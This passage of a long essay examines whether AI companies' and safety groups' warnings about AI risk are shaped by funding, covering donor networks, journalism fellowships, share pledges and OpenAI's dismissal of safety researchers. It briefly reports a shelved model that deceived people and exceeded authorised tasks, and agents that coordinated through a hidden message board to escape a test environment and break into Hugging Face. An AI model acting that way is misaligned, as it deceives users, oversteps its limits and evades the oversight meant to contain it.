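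One of those hosts was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was also President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025, responding to an essay in which Clark described his fears about AI, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, TechCrunch). He said Anthropic was using fear to get laws passed that would bury smaller startups in paperwork. One good fact in his favour was that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53, a California law that makes large AI companies report on safety.

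SB 53 is a poor tool for this purpose. It is aimed at large companies, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it adds to Anthropic's paperwork and spares most of the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. Anthropic also pressed in 2024 for changes that softened SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, and never formally endorsed it. Zeff, who heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech, thought it sounded sincere, and added that a really sophisticated strategist would not make an enemy of the federal government. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Amodei replied with a long statement saying that Anthropic supported startups and American leadership in AI.

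OpenAI fits the capture theory even less well, because it worked against the regulation its warnings were supposedly meant to bring about. By 2025 its policy staff were lobbying against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, while its researchers kept publishing reports about the dangers of AI. Its president, Greg Brockman, became one of the main backers of a political fund that opposes AI regulation.

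A critic can drop the claim of regulatory capture and still argue that the warnings are marketing. On this view, a company talks about danger in general terms, which makes its product sound impressive, but opposes specific rules that would cost it money. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this. A better test is therefore whether companies accept losses that a firm interested only in marketing would avoid.

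### What the companies have given up

Suppose a safety measure costs a company income but improves its reputation. A company that cares only about money will take the measure if the reputational gain is worth more than the lost income. A company that also values reducing the danger may take it even when the lost income is greater. Taking the measure is therefore evidence of concern only when it costs more than the reputational gain is worth, and outsiders seldom know either amount.

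OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Outsiders could not have discovered these results for themselves before release, yet OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned. This is decent evidence that its internal tests can stop a product.

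The decision is weaker evidence about motives. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as dangerous, and customers would have noticed. An ordinary software company might have made the same decision about a program that kept deleting files. The cost was also limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as quality control. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training, and usually the most expensive) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause probably costs more in the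 short run because it holds back products that customers would pay for now.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who themselves warn about advanced AI, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. One reason to expect a small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can start the big training run in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

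This estimate doesn't settle the sales argument, which is about money rather than danger. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue and still do almost nothing for anyone's safety. But if the company can recover most of the lost time through research, it will probably recover much of the lost income too, so the delay would cost it little. The timing is also ambiguous. Amodei made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it could no longer reduce the price at which the company had sold them. But many employees could not sell until spring 2027, so they would lose money if investors disliked the news.

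Neither act, then, refutes the claim that alarm is good for business. Both count against the cruder claim that the companies don't believe their own warnings at all, because such a company would have little reason to withhold a finished model over alignment tests. A year-long pause while a rival kept gaining customers would be much better evidence of concern than either act.

Individuals have sometimes given up more in proportion to what they had. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Lichtenberg (2026) recounted for Fortune in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. By the usual account he left two months before his shares were due to vest, or become his to keep. He wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and it would have been strange for Anthropic to arrange an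 attack on itself shortly before it went public.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build human-level AI, gave a different explanation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He described Coxon as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who took jobs at the labs and then chose when to go public, with help from a network that knows how to handle the press. Goertzel accepts that the fear is sincere but objects to who amplified it, so his criticism belongs to the network argument.

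### The network argument

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem". Her map has hundreds of entries, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The circle includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. By her account, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. She concluded that the ecosystem is "a top down one" and not a grassroots movement.

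The donors and grants are largely public, so the first part of this argument is well supported. The conclusion needs more evidence, because a map of who funds whom would look the same whether donors shaped their grantees' opinions or chose people who already held them. MIRI's founder had reached his views years before Open Philanthropy existed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that many organisations on the map share vocabulary without coordinating their work.

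The network argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. If donors fund only people who sincerely agree with them, the public still hears from fifty organisations and assumes that fifty groups of experts have looked into the matter separately. But when the errors in *n* judgements have a correlation of *r*, those judgements contain only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten organisations are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk organisations, and some of their agreement surely comes from looking at the same evidence, which is not a fault. Still, the number of organisations that share a concern is a bad guide to how worried we should be.

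Sacks went much further, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI with "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. A month earlier, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had denounced an "AI safety industrial complex". Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

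The poll cannot support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz gives away. If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, we would also expect Americans to repeat the donors' particular fears. Adelstein said that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and Zeff cites a study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. Such answers depend, however, on how pollsters ask the questions. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wants the benefits of AI.

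### Fellows in Congress and in newsrooms

Two fellowship programmes are stronger evidence for the network argument than the map is, because they place people in government and journalism. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in Washington, largely with money from Open Philanthropy. Some fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that deal with science and commerce, according to a summary in The New American, a conservative magazine that regards the programme as a takeover. Others worked on AI policy at think tanks.

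The placements and the money are on record, and a congressional office short of technical staff has good reason to accept a free expert. The claim that the fellows moved policy towards their funder's views is an inference. Testing it would require comparing the actions of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not. The comparison would have to allow for legislators' existing views, since those who already worry about AI are more likely to want a fellow.

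The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does something similar for newsrooms. It trains reporters for three months, then places them at a news organisation for nine. Its *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Its hosts have included CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review, and its partner newsrooms now include Fortune and TechCrunch, both of which have covered this dispute. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of grants, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Tallinn.

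In November 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what that year's fellows had published. It found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and inferred that the donors were amplifying their own concerns. The programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. An externally paid fellow joined NBC News a month before the network announced major layoffs.

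The review has no comparison group. Reporters who cover AI write about its dangers anyway, and editors like bad news. To show that the money made a difference, the Examiner needed to compare the fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms. Many of the review's examples also fit the donors' interests badly. Stories about chatbots and eating disorders, student cheating, bigoted answers or data centres' electricity use concern harms that people in effective altruism often treat as secondary. Stories about models that pursue their own ends and mislead users fit much better.

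Critics have a stronger case against Tarbell's recruitment than against its fellows' articles. Cillian Crosson, its director, told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms are completely independent of Tarbell, and Tarbell promised on its website to judge applicants on journalistic merit and understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. But when it advertised its 2025 placements, it described the ideal applicant as someone concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. The next year, it asked instead for people who were thinking deeply about the implications of advanced AI. A funder can influence coverage by choosing reporters who already share its concerns, even if it keeps a promise never to interfere with their stories.

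In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, several critics argued that these connections form a single system. Bass (2026) gave the most complete statement of this network view in posts on X, where he said that he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. By his figures, Moskovitz's Anthropic shares grew in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass places the shares in the Good Ventures Foundation, although Moskovitz and his wife have not said who holds them. In Bass's account, the same pool of money supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and Tarbell, whose reporters warn the public about them. He argues that the warnings therefore become louder as Anthropic grows, whether or not the danger increases, and that nobody who depends on the money can afford to let Anthropic fail.

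The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes the same "reinforcing system" and adds that former campaigners against online disinformation, whom the foundation sees as censors, are moving into AI. Its main example is one adviser to an OpenAI grant programme. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), written for the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge about Anthropic's allies.

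Bass is wrong to say that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no company money, and a link through a donor's shares is much weaker than a salary. Many of the groups he has in mind want rules, or a halt, that would reduce Anthropic's profits, so their warnings would protect donors' money only if regulation ended up helping Anthropic. The network argument therefore depends on the capture argument, which is the weaker part of the case against the companies.

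The groups also haven't behaved as if their income depended on Anthropic's share price. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The centre had joined a public statement that contrasted Anthropic's safety branding with what the centre called a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". A few years earlier, it had received nearly half its revenue from Open Philanthropy. One of the network's best-known members would be unlikely to publish such criticism just before trading began if the network's purpose were to keep Anthropic's shares high.

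### The subpoenas and the NBC story

OpenAI had suspicions about who was paying its critics. After Elon Musk sued the company for straying from its nonprofit mission, several nonprofits also opposed its plan to restructure, and one of them, Encode, filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other groups for their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit.

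Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the opposition had "raised transparency questions about who was funding them" and whether they were coordinating. These questions had some basis for one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave it money in 2015. But a ten-year-old grant is weak evidence of a plot, and the groups denied that Musk was directing them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI received no subpoena, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community is also critical of Musk's AI company, xAI. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

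The affair then gave Tarbell's critics their clearest example. An NBC News reporter wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute was one of Tarbell's donors. After OpenAI complained privately, NBC quietly added a disclosure to the story, according to a Semafor passage that Roush (2025) quotes. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 percent of what Tarbell has received, so it is hard to believe that the money bought the article. NBC should still have told readers about the connection from the start.

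Tarbell told Semafor, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Tarbell's AI newsletter Transformer, names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder, bars funders from any role in choosing or reviewing stories, and commits the newsletter to a disclosure whenever it covers a funder or interviews a funder's employee. OpenAI would have had no grounds for complaint if NBC had followed the same disclosure rule.

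Small ties can still fall outside rules about large donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell partly because fellows who had interviewed him wrote more accurate articles than most journalists. He stressed that he did not mean they shared his opinions. That is a sensible reason to support a programme, but it also means that a source was helping to fund reporters who might interview him again.

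In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, with a new fund that makes grants directly to newsrooms (Tani, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Semafor, 2026). This raises the stakes, because a newsroom that depends on a grant has more to lose than one that hosts a single fellow. AI companies also fund journalism programmes. The Lenfest Institute is expanding its newsroom AI fellowships with OpenAI's support, according to a notice in its *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026).

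### Money on the other side

Critics of the donors behind AI-risk warnings have wealthy donors too. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to fight AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. It copied the methods of Fairshake, a fund that had spent heavily on elections for the cryptocurrency industry. By 2026 it had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, a critical newsletter article.

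A second group, Innovation Council Action, appeared in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million, and Sacks welcomed it. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found that the group had produced little beyond a defunct political committee and an unpopular video. Transformer's publisher depends on Coefficient Giving, so the article comes from the opposing side of the dispute.

Both sides pursue online creators, and fear is useful to both, though they warn of different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where campaigners, including the former Anthropic security engineer Jeffrey Ladish, discussed how to tell ordinary people that rogue AI could wipe them out. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, had a marketing agency offer influencers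 deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on the threat from China.

Supporters of regulation have also drawn on company money. Gizmodo reported that a rival group that former congressman Brad Carson was setting up expected donations from Anthropic's executives and employees. In February 2026 Anthropic itself announced a $20 million gift to Carson's organisation. This is better evidence for Sacks's claim than anything in Clark's essay, because an AI company was paying to elect people who favour regulation. The same critics have looked for hidden sponsors behind smaller campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who leads Humans First, was the conservative face of a movement launched by effective altruists.

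Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that was among the seven groups OpenAI subpoenaed. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by Model Republic, he tried to find out who was behind the attacks of September 2026. With help from AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches and picked out dozens of accounts. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon's thread, which had reached 173 million views, and after an essay by Amodei about slowing the frontier.

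Johnston concluded that much of the criticism came from or spread through accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the All-In podcast. He said the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

His method has the same weakness as the maps he was answering. He chose accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so he cannot tell us what share of all such criticism came from people with industry ties. We would also see a sudden rise in criticism after a thread that millions of people read if the critics were simply annoyed. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who thinks the fears are industry hype.

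## The view that ties to AI companies soften the warnings

Some of the sharpest critics of the field's ties to AI companies also fear advanced AI. They think shared donors, friendships and career hopes make risk organisations too gentle with the companies. This is compatible with part of the network argument, because a donor who owns Anthropic shares might gladly pay for warnings that AI could end humanity but hesitate to pay for a campaign to shut Anthropic down.

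### How criticism could go missing

In March 2026 a critic within effective altruism published an essay describing the problem as a loop. The movement ranked AI safety among its top causes, so its members took jobs at AI companies. Some of those companies became so valuable that the employees grew rich from their shares. They now plan to give much of the money away through charities and advisers that the movement built, and some of it will reach the organisations that monitor their employers. The critic called this loop "Moloch", a name the blogger Scott Alexander had used for traps that nobody designs and nobody can escape alone.

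Ties to AI companies could gradually filter out criticism. Someone who works at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company at the frontier is better than none. That person will tend to see a test that feeds into Anthropic's safety policy as more useful than a protest outside its offices, and to fund the test. Applicants notice which proposals succeed and write similar ones. Researchers who hope to work at an AI company also have a reason to phrase their findings politely. The people involved also know each other. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco.

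On this account, funding can soften the warnings even if nobody changes their mind or suppresses a report. Suppose that a milder and a harsher group of organisations start with equal budgets, and that donors prefer the milder group. If its budget grows by 40 percent a year while the other's grows by 10 percent, it will have 77 percent of the money after five years. The harsher organisations still give the same warnings, but with far fewer staff than the milder ones.

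The critic thought capture begins when a recipient can no longer publish something that would hurt its funder, even if it never has anything like that to publish. In the Institute of Medicine's terms, this is a risk of undue influence. It is harder to establish whether the influence has occurred, because there is no record of a report that nobody wrote.

### PauseAI US and the missing grant

Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, told potential donors that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". She has since written that Open Philanthropy gave nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so because it serves Anthropic's interests.

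The suspicion had some basis. Open Philanthropy's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. But a refusal is weak evidence of a motive, because a funder with no ties to any company might also have doubted that a pause was achievable, or that a new protest group was the best way to get one.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered complaints of this kind in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the funding opportunities it saw, for many reasons, and that most guesses about particular refusals were wrong. Sometimes, he said, it thought a project was good but better suited to another donor, such as one without its connections to AI companies. He also called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that senior people at grantee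 organisations criticised them too rarely. But he said several grantees did so regularly, and some advocated policies that nearly all the frontier companies opposed.

His evidence for this was uneven. A colleague had collected examples of staff and grantees attacking the companies, but two of the writers on the list worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser withdrew those examples. His main point is sound, but it also makes the charge almost impossible to test from outside, because a refusal that reveals nothing about its reasons is not evidence for or against the funder. A fair test would compare the success rates of applicants of similar quality who differ in how hostile they are to the companies, and only the funder has the records for that.

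The same discussion produced better evidence that donors' preferences can close off a whole area of work. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said other donors had money for such work but good proposals were lacking. A critic replied that those donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so a single foundation's reluctance would deter people from starting such groups. This shows how a large donor can shape a field, but the reluctance concerned political alignment, so it doesn't show that this donor favours Anthropic.

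PauseAI US did find money elsewhere. Elmore has named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and one individual reported giving $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is Tallinn's, so money from an early investor in Anthropic went to a group that wants to stop what Anthropic is doing. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge.

Tallinn generally leaves the votes on the fund's grants to others. One critic said he does this because of his investments. Another participant in the discussion, whom others treated as better informed about the fund, thought his reasons were mostly unrelated to them. Delegating makes it harder for his shareholding to affect a particular grant, but it protects less against bias among the people he delegates to, who may have friends at the companies or hope to work there.

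### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

The dispute over PauseAI US concerned one donor with a stake in Anthropic. There may soon be thousands.

The founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, are not binding. In its stock market filing, the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Fortune). The founders have not settled the recipients, the amounts or the timing.

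Giving the shares away would not end the founders' interest in the company either. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, they together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. (The figure in the headline uses an earlier, lower share price.) Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she holds at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the stock market debut. A founder could therefore donate 98 percent of those shares and still help to run the company.

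The employees' money is more certain and will arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more at $95 a share.

This match strengthens the conflict of interest. An employee who pledges $2.5 million in shares at the higher rate directs $10 million to charity. If the share price then falls by 10 percent, the charities lose $1 million. An employee who would not mind a personal loss might still care a great deal about the charities' loss, so pledging shares does not remove the reason to want a high share price.

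Anthropic's public benefit fund may grow too. According to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the initial 5 percent each time its value rises by half. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has mentioned large donations to nonprofits as one possible use.

Karnofsky noticed early that some of this wealth might reach the people who check Anthropic's work. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, his job at the company centres on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. In February 2026 he explained a major revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and took "significant responsibility" for it. The revision dropped what many readers had understood as a promise to pause alone if the risks grew too great, and moved towards review by outside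 bodies. It required reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky pointed out that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

Some of the nonprofits were better prepared for this than others when Transformer asked about their rules the following month. METR said it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was generally stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from company staff.

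Much of the money may pass through advisers such as Coefficient Giving, which invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He added that nobody could predict how much Coefficient Giving would receive, because Anthropic's donors are "just [a] bunch of individuals".

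Those individuals' actions so far only partly support the charge. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 political donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Most appeared to back candidates who wanted stricter AI rules than their opponents did. People who cared only about their shares would hardly do that. Yet Anthropic itself supports some regulation, and has given $40 million to Public First Action, Brad Carson's organisation. Anthropic (2026) restricted the money to public education and policy work, and barred its use to influence the election of any candidate. Employees who back moderate rules are therefore agreeing with their employer. Large gifts to groups that want to stop frontier training altogether would be much stronger evidence of their independence.

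### Whether safety staff should hold shares

When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, followed Karnofsky to Anthropic, he said publicly that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving, or with his Anthropic shares losing their value. His new work concerned the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles that shape it. A critic asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that someone who might conclude that further training is unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

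Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Money might distort his beliefs about the risk, or it might tempt him to act against accurate beliefs. Refusing the shares would do much to solve both problems. But the sums were too large for him to turn down casually, because he could donate the money and because he valued security, freedom in his later career and the ability to help his family. He planned to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider once he knew the job better.

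He was less sure what the general rule should be. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash and match their colleagues' total pay. If safety staff instead gave up their shares without compensation, they would earn much less than the people who make the models more capable, and some good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work. That is a good objection to voluntary sacrifice, but it doesn't weaken the case for equal pay in cash.

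An Anthropic employee who holds shares, and had pledged half of them to charity, disagreed. The employee could not recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing inside the company for something expensive. Other influences seemed far stronger, such as friends, status and the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco. The employee also claimed that giving up the shares would leave "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues with similar charitable aims held vastly more.

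Critics replied that people are often unaware of what sways them, which is also why the Institute of Medicine's committee distrusted self-reports. The 99 percent argument makes any one employee's shares look less important, but it also makes the conflict much wider, a consequence the employee didn't draw. If colleagues' fortunes give someone a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, they give the same reason to every charity worker who hopes for a share of those donations, including people at organisations that assess the company.

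A rule on personal shares for people who set safety policy would also have to cover their spouses. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders, whose stakes average about $20 billion each at the offering price, so declining his own shares would have made almost no difference to his household's interest in the company.

Shares also affect whether other people believe a warning. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Inside a company, holding shares may instead make a warning more persuasive. One participant in the debate about Carlsmith suggested that colleagues would listen more readily to someone who said that a safety measure would cost them both money.

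### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator that refuses every donation still needs AI company employees who are willing to talk to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to help investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Within weeks, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had cited his way of communicating with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In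 the letter, the three warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI disputed this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

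The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have lost his job over his contact with METR, and OpenAI could sincerely regard that contact as a breach of its confidentiality rules. Without seeing the rules and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether he broke a reasonable policy or OpenAI used the policy to punish him for being candid.

OpenAI's history doesn't settle the question either. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported the earlier dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to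 the magazine. The dismissals could reflect hostility to safety researchers or a strict policy on leaks that applies to everyone. To tell which, we would need to know how often OpenAI dismisses other staff for similar conduct.

The dismissals may hamper evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs has reason to answer an outsider's questions narrowly and check each answer with a lawyer first. METR had already published its August report, so any effect would be on later investigations.

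### What access and new donors can offset

Defenders of close ties say outsiders would know far less without them. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web. The investigation described how the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board before getting out of their test environment, which nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's public products. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that governments had struggled to keep staff with the necessary skills.

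This is a strong argument for having access, but it doesn't address the worry about what people do to keep it. METR has admitted that it held back some claims. The ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues for paying researchers outside the companies because they may feel freer to disagree with the companies and point out irresponsible conduct. The fund was asking for donations, so it had its own reason to say this. Still, the two arguments are compatible, because the field needs both people with inside knowledge and people who can criticise the companies harshly without losing anything.

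More donors could help support the second group. By late 2024 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 philanthropists besides Moskovitz and Tuna on catastrophic risks, and Muehlhauser said it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in a year. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy admitted that it provided too large a share of the field's funding and asked others to correct its blind spots. The Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton foundations have also begun to fund work on AI safety or governance.

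The largest new sources of funding are the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's owners. The rivalry between the two companies may protect some criticism, since an organisation that offends one company's donors can apply to the other's. It will do little for groups such as PauseAI US, whose demands would hurt both companies. The Next Web adds that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies. Competitive pressure on those companies might be at its worst at the same time.

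### Predictions for 2031

The critic who described the loop offered three predictions that would support the charge if they came true within five years, by early 2031:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares supplies a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, which the critic put at more than 40 percent.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
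- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other donors outside the industry.

The critic would accept being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

None of this can be checked yet, because most of Anthropic's staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. The critic also had no figure for how much of the funding now comes from Anthropic money, so there is no baseline for comparison.

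The first prediction looks likely to come true. Suppose all other donors gave AI safety nonprofits $300 million a year. Anthropic money would then make up more than 40 percent of the nonprofits' funding once it exceeded $200 million a year. The staff pledges and the company's match come to about $76 billion at $95 a share. If donors paid out a tenth of that each year, less than 3 percent of the annual payments would be enough to pass 40 percent. This would show that the field depends on Anthropic's wealth, which is the conflict of interest, but not that anyone had softened a warning.

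The second prediction tests the charge more directly because it compares critics of the companies with everyone else, but campaign groups might grow slowly for other reasons, such as poor management or waning public interest. The third is the weakest because METR's own rules exclude some donors at Anthropic, including executives and the people METR works with on major risk decisions. METR could therefore fall behind other evaluators even if everyone at the company admired its work.

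The thresholds are also somewhat open to argument. If Anthropic money made up 45 percent of the total and sources outside the industry 52 percent, the figures would satisfy both the prediction and half of the test for its failure. It's unclear how to count Moskovitz, who made his first fortune from Facebook and later invested in Anthropic. Much of the staff money will pass through donor-advised funds, which hold charitable gifts until the donor recommends a recipient. These funds have no deadline for paying out, and a charity may list the fund in its accounts without naming the donor.

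## The view that warnings should be judged on their evidence

The complaints that warnings about AI are too loud and that they are too mild are both based on who paid for the warnings. Defenders of the risk organisations reply that the source of funding doesn't show whether a warning is true. An umbrella seller has an interest in forecasting rain, but it may still rain, and people should judge the forecast by looking at the sky.

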